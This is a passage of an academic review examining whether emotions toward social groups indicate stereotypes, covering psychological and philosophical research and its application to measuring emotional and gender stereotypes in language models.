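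Mackie and colleagues describe two ways such emotions arise. One is appraisal, as in Cottrell and Neuberg's theory, except that people judge events by their effect on the group they currently identify with. This route supports inferring beliefs from emotions. The other is emotional self-stereotyping, in which people adopt the feelings they think are typical of their own group.

In an experiment on self-stereotyping, people first reported how much fear they felt as individuals. They reported slightly more when the researchers led them to think of themselves as Americans. The researchers then told them that Americans had reported considerable fear in a recent survey. Those reminded of their nationality again reported the higher level, while those who thought of themselves as individuals repeated their first answer.

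That experiment measured fear in general, not fear of another group. But Mackie and colleagues also apply the idea to rivalries, and say that feeling anger and disgust at Manchester United fans is part of being an Arsenal fan. A new Arsenal supporter could pick up the anger from other fans without forming any view of what United supporters are like. Mackie and colleagues think the two routes probably work together, with repeated appraisals turning into a habit of feeling. But someone who learns the habit from others may not share the belief that started it, so inferring a stereotype from their emotion could attribute to them one they don't hold.

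### Warmth and competence

Cottrell and Neuberg's theory connects emotions with threats, and the *stereotype content model* connects them more directly with traits. According to this model, people want to know two things about a group: whether its intentions are good, and whether it is able to carry them out. The answers place the group on two scales, warmth (traits such as friendly and trustworthy) and competence (traits such as capable and intelligent). The four combinations of high and low should each produce a characteristic emotion:

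- Warm and competent groups, such as the middle class, draw admiration.
- Competent but cold groups, such as the rich, draw envy.
- Warm but incompetent groups, such as elderly people, draw pity.
- Cold and incompetent groups, such as welfare recipients, draw contempt.

In *A Model of (Often Mixed) Stereotype Content* (2002), Fiske, Cuddy and colleagues had 148 students rate social groups on warmth and competence, and used the ratings to sort 24 groups into five clusters. In a later study, a separate sample of 55 students rated how strongly the same groups made people feel each emotion, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). Using separate samples avoids one weakness of Cottrell and Neuberg's questionnaire, because the students who rated emotions could not have been trying to match their own trait ratings.

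| Stereotype of the groups | Admiration | Envy | Pity | Contempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm and competent | 2.72 | 1.57 | 1.42 | 1.43 |
| Competent, not warm | 2.82 | 2.58 | 1.37 | 1.76 |
| Warm, not competent | 2.29 | 1.03 | 3.66 | 1.70 |
| Neither | 1.36 | 1.03 | 3.39 | 2.50 |
| In between | 2.06 | 1.26 | 1.96 | 1.82 |

To infer a stereotype from an emotion, we compare the numbers in that emotion's column. Envy is a good indicator, since only groups seen as competent but cold score above 2. Contempt also peaks clearly for one kind of group. Pity is high for both kinds of group seen as incompetent, so it suggests that people think a group is incapable but doesn't show whether they think it means well. The poorest groups drew more pity than contempt, which Fiske and colleagues had not predicted. Among groups seen as competent, admiration barely differs between warm and cold ones.

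Even envy points only to a broad kind of stereotype. The competent but cold cluster contained Jews, Asians, men, professionals, rich people and educated people. Envy could go with the antisemitic idea of an economic conspiracy or with the very different idea that professors are aloof. The students also answered for society and not for themselves ("As viewed by society, does this group make your group feel …"). Some may have inferred the emotions from the stereotypes they knew, which would make the two match more closely than they do in people's actual feelings.

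The model has some experimental support. *Warmth and Competence as Universal Dimensions of Social Perception* (Cuddy, Fiske and Glick, 2008) describes a study in which researchers varied the status and competitiveness of a fictitious immigrant group. According to the model, high status makes a group seem competent and competition makes it seem cold. As predicted, high-status groups that did not compete drew the most admiration, high-status groups that competed drew the most envy, and low-status groups that did not compete drew the most pity. The model also predicts the most contempt for low-status groups that compete, but they drew less than two of the other three kinds of group. Cuddy and colleagues think that people may have been reluctant to report contempt for anyone. They also note that people do report contempt for real groups of this kind in surveys.

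This experiment comes closer than the surveys to showing that beliefs cause emotions, because people could not already have had feelings about a group that did not exist. It also shows that the most hostile emotion is the hardest to induce in an experiment.

Cottrell and Neuberg object that the model is too coarse, because it combines anger and disgust into "contempt" and leaves out fear. In their data, treating anger and disgust separately fitted the students' answers significantly better for seven of the nine groups. This matters for language models because the profiles that Choenni and colleagues computed include anger, disgust and fear, while the emotion lexicon they used does not include admiration, envy, pity or contempt.

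### From emotion to behaviour

In *The BIAS Map*, Cuddy, Fiske and Glick (2007) extended the model to behaviour. BIAS stands for "behaviors from intergroup affect and stereotypes". On this account, warmth determines whether people actively help a group or attack it, competence determines whether they associate with it or neglect it, and emotions connect the stereotypes to the behaviour. They predict that pity leads people both to help a group and to exclude it, as when someone gives to a charity for disabled people but never considers hiring a disabled person.

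The evidence comes from two surveys with 616 people in total and two experiments with 350. In the larger survey, a telephone poll of 571 American adults, Cuddy and colleagues examined whether emotions *mediate* the link between stereotypes and behaviour, meaning that the statistical link shrinks or disappears once the analysis takes the emotion into account. Contempt fully accounted for the link between coldness and active harm, and pity for the link between incompetence and neglect. Admiration accounted for all or part of the links between stereotypes and the two helpful kinds of behaviour.

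Envy did not mediate any of the links. In the smaller survey, Cuddy and colleagues added questions about anger and found that anger fully accounted for the connection between envy and active harm. So envy toward a successful group may become dangerous only when it turns into anger, perhaps during a crisis. An observer who noticed only the anger would then miss the most useful clue to the stereotype, because envy is much more specific to competent, cold groups than anger is.

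The two experiments again used a fictitious immigrant group. One varied the group's stereotype and the other varied the emotion it supposedly aroused. Both measured how people expected others to behave or how they would behave themselves. The results support the claim that stereotypes and emotions each influence intended behaviour, but inferring a stereotype from an emotion depends on the earlier step, from belief to feeling.

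A replication with 244 people in Norway, *Emotions as mediators of the stereotype–discrimination relationship*, again found that emotions mediated the effect of stereotypes on intended behaviour. But for each of the four kinds of behaviour, only one emotion mediated the effect, whereas the BIAS map predicts two. The general sequence from stereotype to emotion to behaviour was better supported than the specific links within it. This makes it harder to infer a stereotype from an emotion, which requires knowing which emotion goes with which stereotype.

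### What a researcher can infer

The evidence supports using an emotion to narrow the set of likely stereotypes, and some emotions narrow it more than others. Envy suggests that people see a group as able and unfriendly, and pity suggests that they see it as incapable. Disgust is a reason to check early for beliefs about disease or immorality, though beliefs about unfairness are about as likely to go with it. Anger suggests that people think a group is in their way, but it gives little evidence of how.

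Suppose a researcher finds a lot of disgust in the words a model associates with gay men. Cottrell and Neuberg expected their student participants to see gay men as a threat to values and to health, the latter because of an association with HIV and AIDS. The researcher could check whether naming gay men makes words such as *contagious* or *immoral* more probable than naming other groups does. If it does, those words are the evidence of a stereotype, and the disgust was only a reason to look for them. If it doesn't, the researcher should test for other beliefs before concluding there is no stereotype.

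Starting from emotions, as Choenni and colleagues recommend, would save effort in a study of several hundred groups, where nobody could test every trait for every group. But a researcher who looks only for stereotypes suggested by an emotion will miss those that involve little emotion, such as the one about Romanians and gymnastics.

### Why the chain may not hold in a language model

In people, a belief about a group can lead to an emotion because they have something to lose. A student who believes that a group steals may worry about their car and feel anger, which prepares them to protect it. A model such as BERT has no property or body to protect, and it belongs to no group whose interests it could defend. It has no evident counterpart to the appraisal that is supposed to turn a belief into an emotion.

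The measurements also differ. An emotion profile is only a count of labelled words, so a single word such as *greedy* can count as both a belief about a group and a feeling toward it. Any match between the two would then be partly a result of the method.

A model could still have learned the human pattern from its training text. People who think a group is dangerous presumably write about the danger and use frightened language, often in the same paragraph. A model that learned to predict such text would link the group with both danger and fear, without appraising anything. In that case, fear-related words would be a clue to a stereotype of danger, just as they are in the training text.

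Intergroup emotions theory gives a reason to expect this clue to be weaker in a model than in a person. Training text comes from police officers and people they have arrested, and from both Arsenal and United fans. A profile computed from this mixture may combine one group's anger with another's pride without reflecting any single belief. Some writers will also have been repeating feelings common in their group. In this respect, a model that reproduces angry phrases about a rival is more like the new supporter who has picked up the chants than the student whose car is missing.

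Cottrell and Neuberg's comparison of distances could be adapted to test whether a model's emotional associations with groups reflect the threats it associates with them. A researcher would measure the threats with one set of prompts and the emotions with another, leaving out of the emotion count any word that names a threat. The researcher could then check whether groups associated with similar threats are also associated with similar emotions. A correlation near the students' 0.41 would suggest that emotions are about as useful a clue to threats in the model as they were in the students, while a correlation near zero would mean that the model's emotional words are a poor clue to the threats.

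## The view that feelings and stereotypes are separate, and the reply

Some psychologists think the link between feelings and stereotypes is weak even in people. They think disliking a group and stereotyping it are different mental states that people learn in different ways and can have in any combination. If so, a researcher who found that people feel strongly about a group would still know little about what they think its members are like. Others reply that hardly any stereotype is free of feeling, and that the two seem separate only when researchers choose unusually neutral stereotypes.

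### Two tests that did not correlate

The best-known evidence that feelings and stereotypes are separate comes from Amodio and Devine's *Stereotyping and Evaluation in Implicit Race Bias* (2006). The two psychologists used the implicit association test (IAT), which estimates how strong a person's associations are from how quickly they sort words and faces.

Their first test measured feeling. Students saw Black and white men's faces and words such as *rainbow* and *vomit*, one at a time, and sorted each by pressing one of two keys. In one block of 40 trials, one key was for Black faces and unpleasant words, and the other was for white faces and pleasant words. In another block, the pairing was reversed. A student who sorted faster in the first block presumably associates unpleasant things more with Black people than with white people. The score is the difference between the average times in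 the two blocks, divided by the standard deviation of the times.

The second test measured stereotyping and worked the same way, but with "mental" words (*math*, *brainy*, *scientist*) and "physical" words (*athletic*, *basketball*, *dance*) in place of the pleasant and unpleasant ones. Amodio and Devine chose these because intelligence, athletic ability and rhythm are central to the American stereotype of Black people, and because both categories are fairly pleasant. A separate group of students rated how favourable the words were on a scale from 1 to 9. The average ratings were 7.06 for the mental words, 6.22 for the physical words, 7.93 for the pleasant words and 1.75 for the unpleasant ones.

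In Study 1, 151 white students took both tests. On average they showed both biases, scoring 0.51 for feeling and 0.17 for stereotyping, but the correlation between the two was only 0.06. A student's reaction to Black faces barely predicted how strongly the student linked Black people with sport rather than study.

The 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.10 to 0.22, so a strong correlation between the scores is unlikely. The underlying associations could still be more closely related than the scores are, because noise in reaction times weakens the measured correlation. If each test had a reliability of 0.5, where 1 means no noise, a true correlation of 0.4 would show up as 0.2.

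The feeling test also measures only valence (how positive or negative a response is), so it doesn't distinguish fear from disgust or envy. The result from Study 1 therefore counts against inferring a stereotype from general dislike, but it doesn't directly contradict Cottrell and Neuberg's theory, which is about specific emotions.

### What each test predicted

If feeling and stereotyping are separate, they should also affect different kinds of behaviour. Amodio and Devine expected stereotyping to influence judgements about people and feeling to influence whether someone approaches or avoids them.

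Thirty-six white students in Study 2 read an essay with some spelling and grammar mistakes. A form described the writer as a 19-year-old African American man from Milwaukee. The students rated how lazy, dishonest, unintelligent and trustworthy he seemed, and how much they would like to get to know him. Then they took the two IATs.

In Study 3, the IATs and the measures of behaviour were several weeks apart, and 21 students had complete data from both sessions. In the second session, they expected to work with a partner called Darnell Stewart or Tyrone Washington, who did not exist. They predicted how well they and the partner would do on tests of maths, verbal skills, sport and popular culture. An experimenter then asked them to wait in a row of eight chairs, with the partner's coat and backpack on the first, and secretly noted where they sat. On average, they sat 1.7 chairs away from the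 partner's belongings.

The coefficients in the table show how many standard deviations the outcome changed when a student's score on one IAT was one standard deviation higher and the score on the other IAT stayed the same.

| Outcome | Stereotyping IAT | Feeling IAT |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the writer as lazy, dishonest and so on | 0.39 | −0.23 |
| Wanting the writer as a friend | 0.01 | −0.32 |
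| Expecting the partner to fit the stereotype | 0.47 | −0.25 |
| Sitting further from the partner's things | −0.09 | 0.44 |

The theory correctly predicts which coefficient is larger in each row. The friendship result was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.08), but students with more negative feeling scores also rated African Americans lower on a "feelings thermometer".

The most interesting result is that a test about sport and study, which was meant to be nearly neutral, predicted ratings of the writer as *lazy*, *dishonest* and *unintelligent*. The feeling test did not predict these ratings, and its coefficient was slightly in the opposite direction, although one would expect people who dislike a group to be more likely to insult its members. Amodio and Devine explain this by saying that the parts of a stereotype are linked, so that thinking of one brings the others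 to mind.

They concede that the samples were small, but argue that low statistical power cannot explain the pattern, because each null result came alongside a significant one. This does not rule out low power, since one test can reach significance while the other narrowly misses it by chance. Showing that the two differ requires comparing their coefficients directly. With 21 students, chance could change any of these numbers a good deal. In Study 3, for example, the correlation between the two IATs was 0.02, but the data are compatible with anything from about −0.4 to 0.45. The case for separation therefore rests mostly on Study 1, with the behavioural results as suggestive support.

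### Hot feelings and cold stereotypes

Amodio and Devine expected feelings and stereotypes to be separate because of findings in neuroscience. Research on fear learning suggests that the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, learns emotional associations quickly, sometimes after one bad experience, and loses them slowly. Knowledge about what things are like depends more on the neocortex, the brain's outer layer. Patients with a damaged amygdala can keep this knowledge while losing the bodily fear response that conditioning normally produces. Mice can learn to fear something without having any concepts that could be put into words. If prejudice works like these emotional associations and stereotyping works like knowledge about things, a person could easily acquire one without the other.

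Madva and Brownstein (2015), in *The Blurry Boundary between Stereotyping and Evaluation in Implicit Cognition*, criticise the view that feelings and stereotypes are separate, but first describe two further findings that support it. In an experiment by Chad Forbes and Toni Schmader, changing women's feelings about maths seemed to affect their effort, while changing a stereotype affected their results. Some women repeatedly paired the phrase "I like" with words about maths. The next day they spent longer on a maths test and attempted more problems, but did not get more of them right. Women who had instead paired maths words with the phrase "women are good at" did perform better.

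The other finding comes from a computer simulation in which people decide quickly whether to shoot men who may or may not be armed. Jack Glaser and Eric Knowles found that an IAT linking race with weapons predicted a tendency to shoot unarmed Black men more than unarmed white men, while the ordinary IAT with pleasant and unpleasant words did not.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made a similar distinction in 2010, writing that stereotypes are "more a matter of 'cold' cognitive processing than 'hot' emotion". She describes them as crude rules of thumb that save mental effort and usually don't grow out of an existing prejudice. She therefore sees nothing inherently objectionable about them. Someone can act on a stereotype of women engineers without any hostility to women.

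Choenni and colleagues recommend emotions as a starting point for finding stereotypes in language models. If Anderson is right that most stereotypes involve little emotion, searching for strong emotions would find only an unusual minority.

### The objection that neutral stereotypes are rare

The philosophers Madva and Brownstein think stereotypes always involve some evaluation and feeling. They propose a "one-type" view, on which a biased association is a bundle of thoughts and feelings that activate one another. The amount of feeling in a bundle can range from very little to a lot, but that is a difference of degree.

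Madva and Brownstein draw part of their evidence from a footnote in Amodio and Devine's paper. Before settling on mental and physical words, Amodio and Devine tried building IATs around other common stereotypes of Black Americans (poor versus wealthy, hostile versus friendly, and lazy versus motivated). They set these aside because each was too closely tied to evaluation to serve as an independent measure. Madva and Brownstein think this difficulty shows that most stereotypes aren't nearly neutral, since researchers had to search for one that was.

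Amodio and Devine have a good defence. They wanted to know whether stereotyping and feeling *can* occur separately, and that requires a test that doesn't measure both at once. A correlation between dislike and the association of Black people with hostility would prove little, since *hostile* is an unpleasant word. But the defence also limits what they showed. Someone who wants to infer stereotypes from feelings needs to know how often the two go together among the stereotypes people have, and a sample of stereotypes chosen to be neutral can't show that.

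Madva and Brownstein also doubt that mental and physical words are neutral. People like to be called smart and athletic, and Aristotle defended ruling over foreigners by claiming that they had strong bodies but weaker minds. In a later study, Amodio and Hamilton found that scores on the stereotyping test mostly reflected difficulty in associating Black people with intelligence, rather than ease in associating them with sport. The test was supposed to measure stereotypes apart from feelings, but it seems to have measured a plainly negative stereotype, the belief that Black people are unintelligent.

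This criticism also lends some support to the view that feelings and stereotypes are separate, because the more negative the stereotype in the test was, the more surprising it is that the scores did not rise with dislike. Madva and Brownstein answer that the feeling might have been too faint for the test to detect, or of the wrong kind. Fear for one's safety, for instance, might not show up in a test of general pleasantness. The second suggestion fits the evidence on specific emotions and is easy to test. The first is less satisfying, because one can always suppose that a feeling is too faint to measure, which makes a theory that relies on it hard to refute.

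A stronger point is that two associations can vary independently without being different kinds of mental state. In Amodio and Hamilton's study, people who associated Black people with low intelligence did not necessarily associate them with athletic ability. Both associations are stereotypes, and nobody concludes from this that the mind has separate systems for stereotypes about intelligence and sport. Dislike and the mental–physical stereotype could likewise have a low correlation without being different kinds of mental state.

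The correlation is also much higher for some other groups. Madva and Brownstein cite a study in which people's implicit liking of women correlated at 0.59 with associating women with competence. In another, dislike of Arabs correlated at 0.52 with associating them with incompetence. These stereotypes were overtly good or bad, which probably raised the correlations, but the correlations are still far from perfect. Madva and Brownstein say that proponents of a one-type view have to explain why the correlations don't reach 100%, while proponents of a two-type view have to explain why they are so rarely zero.

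The brain evidence is less decisive than it looked in 2006. Amodio himself wrote in 2010 that the amygdala contributes to attention, vigilance and memory as well as emotion, and that brain scans can't distinguish between its many parts. Even if separate regions handled feeling and knowledge, they might activate each other so reliably that a person never had one response without the other.

### When valence overrides the trait

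*Implicit Stereotypes Reflect Implicit Attitudes* (Kurdi, Ryan and Banaji, 2017), a conference poster, reports high correlations between IATs for stereotypes and IATs for attitudes in three studies. In a test that slightly changed the sport stereotype, White Americans associated *white* with *athletic* and *Black* with *wimpy*, the reverse of the familiar stereotype.

The results probably differ because the tests used different opposites. Amodio and Devine contrasted physical words with mental ones, and both are pleasant, so the test could detect a link between Black people and sport. *Athletic*, however, is more pleasant than *wimpy*. A white participant who responds more positively to white faces will find it easier to pair *athletic* with white, whatever they know about the stereotype. The two results are compatible if people have both associations and the preference for their own group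 is stronger. A test would then detect the stereotype only when the contrasted words are similarly pleasant.

Benedek Kurdi, Thomas Mann, Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji followed this up in 2019 with three kinds of evidence. In the first study, 1,942 people took IATs that measured attitudes and stereotypes about the same groups. The average correlation between the two was 0.31 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.39). In some cases, the two tests seemed to measure almost the same thing. But the average correlation is modest, so implicit attitudes would usually leave most of the variation in stereotype scores unexplained.

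The second study, with 383 people, changed attitudes toward a group by conditioning, repeatedly showing the group together with pleasant or unpleasant things. Stereotype scores changed in parallel, although participants had learned nothing about the trait in question, so the change in feeling had produced the change in belief.

The third study used text instead of people. A word embedding represents each word as a list of numbers calculated from the contexts in which it appears, so words used in similar ways have similar numbers. Using an embedding built from online text, Kurdi and colleagues measured how close the names of 22 social groups were to positive and negative words, and compared this with how close they were to warm and cold words and to competent and incompetent words. Groups closer to positive words were also much closer to warm words, and the relation held for competence too.

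Some of this was bound to happen, because *friendly* and *smart* are themselves positive words. The same problem led Amodio and Devine to drop *hostile* and *lazy*. The study shows that valence and stereotype go together in ordinary writing, but not whether any of the stereotype would remain without the valence.

The third study also answers a different question from Amodio and Devine's. They tested whether people who disliked a group more also stereotyped it more. The embedding study tested whether, in one body of text, the groups described more negatively were also described as colder and less able. The two answers can differ. Suppose everybody in a country thinks bankers are colder than nurses and likes them less. Coldness and dislike then go together across the two groups, yet the people who dislike bankers most may not be the ones who think them coldest. An emotion profile compares groups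 within one model, so the comparison across groups is more relevant to language models.

### When the dislike comes first

Kurdi's conditioning experiment fits the suspicion that stereotypes often justify a dislike people already have. Cottrell and Neuberg treated perceived threats as causes of emotion, but their questionnaire could not rule out that the emotions came first. The psychologist Angela Bahns tested this possibility in three experiments.

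Bahns needed groups about which people had no strong feelings, and chose Eritreans and Mauritanians after a separate sample rated both countries as unfamiliar and close to neutral. In the first experiment, 95 adults watched a screen for about 12 minutes and pressed a key whenever they saw the name of some other country. During this task, one of the two target countries appeared 20 times beside something unpleasant, and the other appeared 20 times beside something pleasant. The unpleasant pictures and words were mostly disgusting for some participants, such as rats and cockroaches, and mostly frightening for others, such as snakes and sharks. None of the unpleasant material was related to immigration or to the people of either country.

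Participants then rated immigrants from both countries on threats such as taking jobs or failing to share American values. In all three experiments, the conditioned dislike increased perceived threat. Participants can't have inferred the threat from what they saw, because seeing a cockroach gives no information about the labour market. More likely, they had a bad feeling about a country and found a reason for it in the threats they were asked about. Most will already have had ideas about immigrants in general that made such reasons easy to find, but those ideas applied equally to both countries.

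The third experiment added information about whether the group was actually threatening. When this information contradicted the feeling, the effect disappeared. Bahns concludes that a threat can justify a dislike only if it is plausible. Unease about a group known to be peaceful doesn't lead people to believe that the group is violent, though it might lead them to believe something else about it.

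Earlier experiments by Christian Crandall, Bahns and others had found a similar limit. People who learned to associate a group with unpleasant things came to see it as less warm, but no less competent. General dislike seems to lead easily to the belief that a group is unfriendly, which is nearly the same thing, but less easily to more specific beliefs.

Phills, Hahn and Gawronski, in *The Bidirectional Causal Relation Between Implicit Stereotypes and Implicit Prejudice*, argue from four experiments, two on fictitious groups and two on real ones, that implicit stereotypes and implicit prejudice influence each other. They draw on the idea that people's associations tend toward consistency, so that linking a group with a good trait makes the group seem good, and bad traits are easier to attach to a group that already seems bad. *Perceived controllability of group membership does not moderate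 individuating information effects* reports a related result. When participants learned things about individuals that contradicted their group's stereotype, their scores changed on both an attitude IAT and a stereotype IAT.

A feeling can still be evidence of a stereotype, whichever came first, but the order affects how much the feeling reveals about the belief's content. If people fear a group because they think it is violent, their fear is a clue to a belief about violence. If they feared the group first and then adopted whatever justification was available, the belief might be about jobs, religion or disease, and what they had recently heard would be a better guide to it than their fear.

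### Two centuries of books

If people adopt whatever available stereotype fits their feelings about a group, the content of stereotypes should change over time while their valence stays much the same. Tessa Charlesworth, Aylin Caliskan and Mahzarin Banaji found this pattern in English-language books published between 1800 and 1999. They used word embeddings for successive decades to find the words and traits most closely associated with various social groups. At least half of a group's top 10 associates changed from one decade to the next, as did at least half of its top 50. Yet the average valence of those words was generally stable.

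Writers might call a group *savage* and *idle* in one period and *criminal* and *backward* in another. The traits differ, and perhaps the excuse for treating the group badly does too, but readers in both periods learn to see the group as bad. Someone who knew only that the group's valence was negative could predict that the next set of words would be unpleasant, but not which words they would be.

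Both sides can use this result. Defenders of the one-type view can point out that the new traits were about as positive or negative as the old ones. Defenders of the two-type view can argue that two things can hardly be the same if one changes while the other doesn't. Some of the turnover in traits may also reflect changes in vocabulary over two centuries, or small differences in the text, which can change which ten words are a word's nearest neighbours. That would exaggerate the change in stereotypes, but it gives no reason to doubt that the valence was stable.

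### Whether an emotion already contains a belief

The dispute so far has been about how often feelings and beliefs go together, but some philosophers think they can't be separated at all, at least where the feeling is an emotion rather than a vague mood. Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum argued that emotions are judgements. Nussbaum described her grief when her mother died as a judgement that someone very important to her was gone. On this view, to be angry with someone is to judge that they have done wrong, and to fear something is to judge that it threatens what one cares about.

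If the judgement theory is right, an emotion toward a group implies a belief about it: no one can fear a group without judging it to be dangerous, and so attributing a trait to its members. This goes further than the appraisal theories behind Cottrell and Neuberg's work, in which a belief normally *causes* the emotion but could in principle be absent.

The standard objection is that people have emotions that persist despite conflicting beliefs, which philosophers call *recalcitrant* emotions. A tourist on a glass walkway over a canyon knows that it will hold and is terrified anyway. Many prejudiced reactions are like this. Someone may sincerely believe that Black men are no more dangerous than anyone else, have good evidence for this, and still tense up when a Black man gets into the lift.

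Tamar Gendler coined the word *alief* for the state such people are in. An alief is a bundle of a thought, a feeling and an impulse to act that arise together regardless of the evidence. Madva and Brownstein describe the content of one as "Black man! Scary! Avoid!" They adopt the idea because it explains how a bias can involve both a stereotype and a feeling without being a belief.

A judgement theorist's best answer is that the person in the lift has two conflicting judgements, a recent, considered one and an older one, perhaps picked up in childhood, that nobody has been able to change. People sometimes hold contradictory beliefs without noticing, and Solomon never thought that the judgements in an emotion had to be deliberate or put into words.

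*Biased by our imaginings*, a paper that treats implicit biases as a kind of imagining, explains why many philosophers are uneasy with this answer. It cites a meta-analysis in which implicit and explicit attitudes correlated at only 0.24, so conflicts between them must be common. If implicit biases are beliefs, many people who reject sexism both believe and don't believe that women are weak. The paper calls this a "widely felt incoherence", though it doesn't consider the objection decisive. The two cases also call for different advice. We would tell someone with two contradictory beliefs to work out which is true, but the tourist has already done that and it didn't help.

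The philosopher Jennifer Nagel questions what Gendler gains by treating thought, feeling and impulse as a single bundle, when one could say that the three simply occur together. Madva and Brownstein reply that treating them as a bundle better predicts what people will do and when a bias will change. They mention a study in which people planned to think the word "safe" whenever they saw a Black face, which reduced their tendency to associate Black men with weapons. Planning to think "quick" or "accurate" did not have this effect. Calming the fear apparently also weakened the stereotype, as one would expect if the two belong to one bundle.

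Recalcitrant emotions are a weaker objection to using emotions to find stereotypes than they might seem. They show that an emotion can occur without a sincere belief, but a stereotype doesn't require sincere belief either, as Blum's example of the pedestrian who grips her bag illustrates. The person in the lift rejects the idea that Black men are dangerous, yet that idea still contributes to the fear. However, the fear reveals little more than that a group seems dangerous, and a group can seem dangerous in many ways.

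### What carries over to language models

The argument from brain anatomy doesn't apply to language models, which have no amygdala that learns from a single fright while another region slowly learns facts. A model learns emotional associations, such as *rabid* with liberals, and stereotypes, such as Romanians with gymnastics, from the same text by the same procedure, and it stores both in the same parameters.

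A single training procedure can produce distinct representations of grammar and geography, and it may do the same for valence ("bad") and traits ("lazy"). Equally unpleasant words often mean different things, and a model that could not tell *lazy* from *violent* would be poor at predicting the next word. So a model must represent something about traits beyond their valence. But only measurement can settle whether its associations with *groups* depend mainly on the traits or mainly on the valence.

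Evidence from text suggests that valence will matter a lot. Models learn from the kind of writing in which Kurdi and the other researchers found valence and stereotype closely tied. Such text also carries information about feelings people don't admit. Bhatia and Walasek (2023), in *Predicting implicit attitudes with natural language data*, used representations derived from text to predict people's implicit attitudes. When researchers removed the dimensions of warmth and competence from word embeddings, measured bias fell about as much as with corrections designed for particular groups. This suggests that a few broad evaluative dimensions account for much of the bias in embeddings. Embeddings are simpler than modern language models, however, because most represent a word with the same numbers in every sentence.

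An emotion profile can't show whether a model's emotional associations and stereotypes are separate, because it counts the same words as evidence of both. A test that contrasts *lazy* with *hard-working* can't show this either. If a model makes *lazy* more probable for a group, the reason may be a specific stereotype or a general tendency to say unpleasant things about that group. Amodio and Devine's solution would work here too. A researcher could compare *lazy* with equally unpleasant words, such as *cruel* or *arrogant*. A model with a specific stereotype would raise the probability of *lazy* more than that of the other words, whereas a model with only a negative association would raise them all by similar amounts.

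That requires word lists rated for more than pleasantness. *Words of Warmth* (Mohammad, 2025) provides warmth ratings for over 26,000 English words, and separate ratings for the two components of warmth, trust and sociability. A researcher could use these to pick words that are equally positive but differ in whether they describe someone as honest or as good company. If a model gave two groups similar valence but associated one with words about honesty and the other with words about friendliness, it would have trait associations that no measure of valence could detect.

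Researchers could also adapt Bahns's experiment to language models, and more cleanly than with people, because they can inspect or invent all the training text. They would make up a group's name and briefly train one copy of a model on passages that place the name near rats, vomit and bad weather but never describe the group's members. They would train a second copy on the same passages with pleasant things in place of the unpleasant ones. If the first copy then gave *violent* or *dishonest* a higher probability for the group than the second did, valence alone would have produced a stereotype. The reverse experiment would train the model to associate the group with a neutral trait, such as a fondness for chess, and check that the group's association with emotional words did not change.

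The results would affect how to read the 2021 profiles. If unpleasant surroundings raised every unpleasant trait by about the same amount, a strongly negative profile would suggest that the model was likely to attribute almost any bad trait to the group, and it would be a mistake to look for one stereotype behind it. If the effect were limited to a few traits, the profile would be a more useful guide, and the next step would be to identify those traits.

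## The view that attributing an emotion to a group is itself a stereotype

When people feel disgust toward a group, an observer still has to infer what they believe about it. Much less inference is needed when people attribute an emotion to the group. Someone who says that women are sad is applying a trait to a group, which is all that a stereotype requires in the neutral sense. So if a language model links sadness with women more than with men, the link is direct evidence of a stereotype. Choenni and colleagues don't allow for this case when they remark that strong emotions are not evidence of stereotypes "per se".

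### Whose emotion is it?

The 2021 emotion profiles mix emotions that a group's members are said to feel with emotions they are said to cause in others. For instance, *angry* and *selfish* both raise a group's anger score, although *selfish* describes someone who makes other people angry. *Selfish* is also direct evidence of a stereotype, because it attributes a trait. But that trait is selfishness, so anyone who read the score as "this group is angry" would have the wrong trait.

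English often uses word endings to distinguish feeling an emotion from provoking it. For an experiment on emotion-scoring software, *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2018) lists words for states of mind, including *annoyed*, *terrified* and *depressed*, separately from words for situations, including *annoying*, *terrifying* and *depressing*. A researcher could sort the words a model uses for a group in the same way and count each kind. Some words would be hard to sort, since a "sad" person may be unhappy or merely pathetic, and a hostile person both feels anger and provokes it.

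Attributing an emotion on a single occasion is not yet a stereotype. Begley's *face to face* describes an experiment by the psychologists Lisa Feldman Barrett and Eliza Bliss-Moreau, who showed people photographs of emotional faces with a line of explanation, such as "buried a family pet". Participants tended to say the women were "emotional" and the men were "having a bad day", even when the expression and the explanation were the same. They saw the same emotion in both sexes but tended to treat it as a lasting trait only in women. In most experiments on language models, researchers ask about single events, so evidence of a stereotype has to come from a pattern across many events.

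### Angry men and sad women

Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024), in *Angry Men, Sad Women*, looked for such a pattern in five chat models (GPT-4, Mistral-7B and three sizes of Llama 2). They took 7,586 short descriptions of events from an international survey, such as "When I had a serious argument with a dear person". They told each model to take the role of a man or a woman and asked for the main emotion it would feel. They used three wordings of the role, which gave 227,580 answers, and kept the 212,936 that were a single word.

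| Emotion | Answers as a man | Answers as a woman |
|---|---|---|
| Anger | 13,173 | 7,042 |
| Pride | 3,275 | 1,392 |
| Sadness | 6,886 | 10,635 |
| Fear | 10,604 | 12,589 |
| Joy | 4,415 | 6,520 |

Every event appeared in both the male and female roles, so the events can't explain the differences. The largest Llama model answered "anger" about five times as often for men as for women (3,270 times against 645), while Mistral had the smallest gaps. Still, 53% of the events that drew anger in the male role also drew it in the female role. The rest shifted mainly to sadness, fear, hurt and betrayal.

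One weakness of the experiment is that its prompts encourage caricature. One of the three wordings tells the model to answer "in strict accordance with the nature of this identity". An actor given that instruction might well play an angry man without believing that men are angry. The experiment therefore shows that the models have learned the association, but it is weaker evidence of how they behave when they aren't asked to play a part.

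Asking a model for stories avoids this problem. In *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes*, Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues (2025) put a trait in the prompt and counted male and female words in the resulting story. With no trait in the prompt, the male share in GPT-4o's stories exceeded the female share by 43 percentage points. Traits that psychologists class as stereotypically feminine, such as empathy, cut this lead by about 21 points, and stereotypically masculine ones raised it by about 10. Many of the traits aren't emotions, so these figures concern gender stereotypes in general. But the results show that a link can run from trait to group as well as from group to trait.

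Xu and Wang (2025), in *From Individuals to Interactions*, had six models write stories about one man and one woman, then counted the emotion words in the sentences about each. Five models used more emotion words for the woman, with a difference of about three words in some cases and 1.5 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.0 Flash used about 4.6 more for the man. Xu and Wang used the same lexicon as Choenni and colleagues, and their counts have the same problem, since a sentence such as "Emma was selfish" would add to Emma's emotion words even though it doesn't describe how she feels.

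### A newer test with a different result

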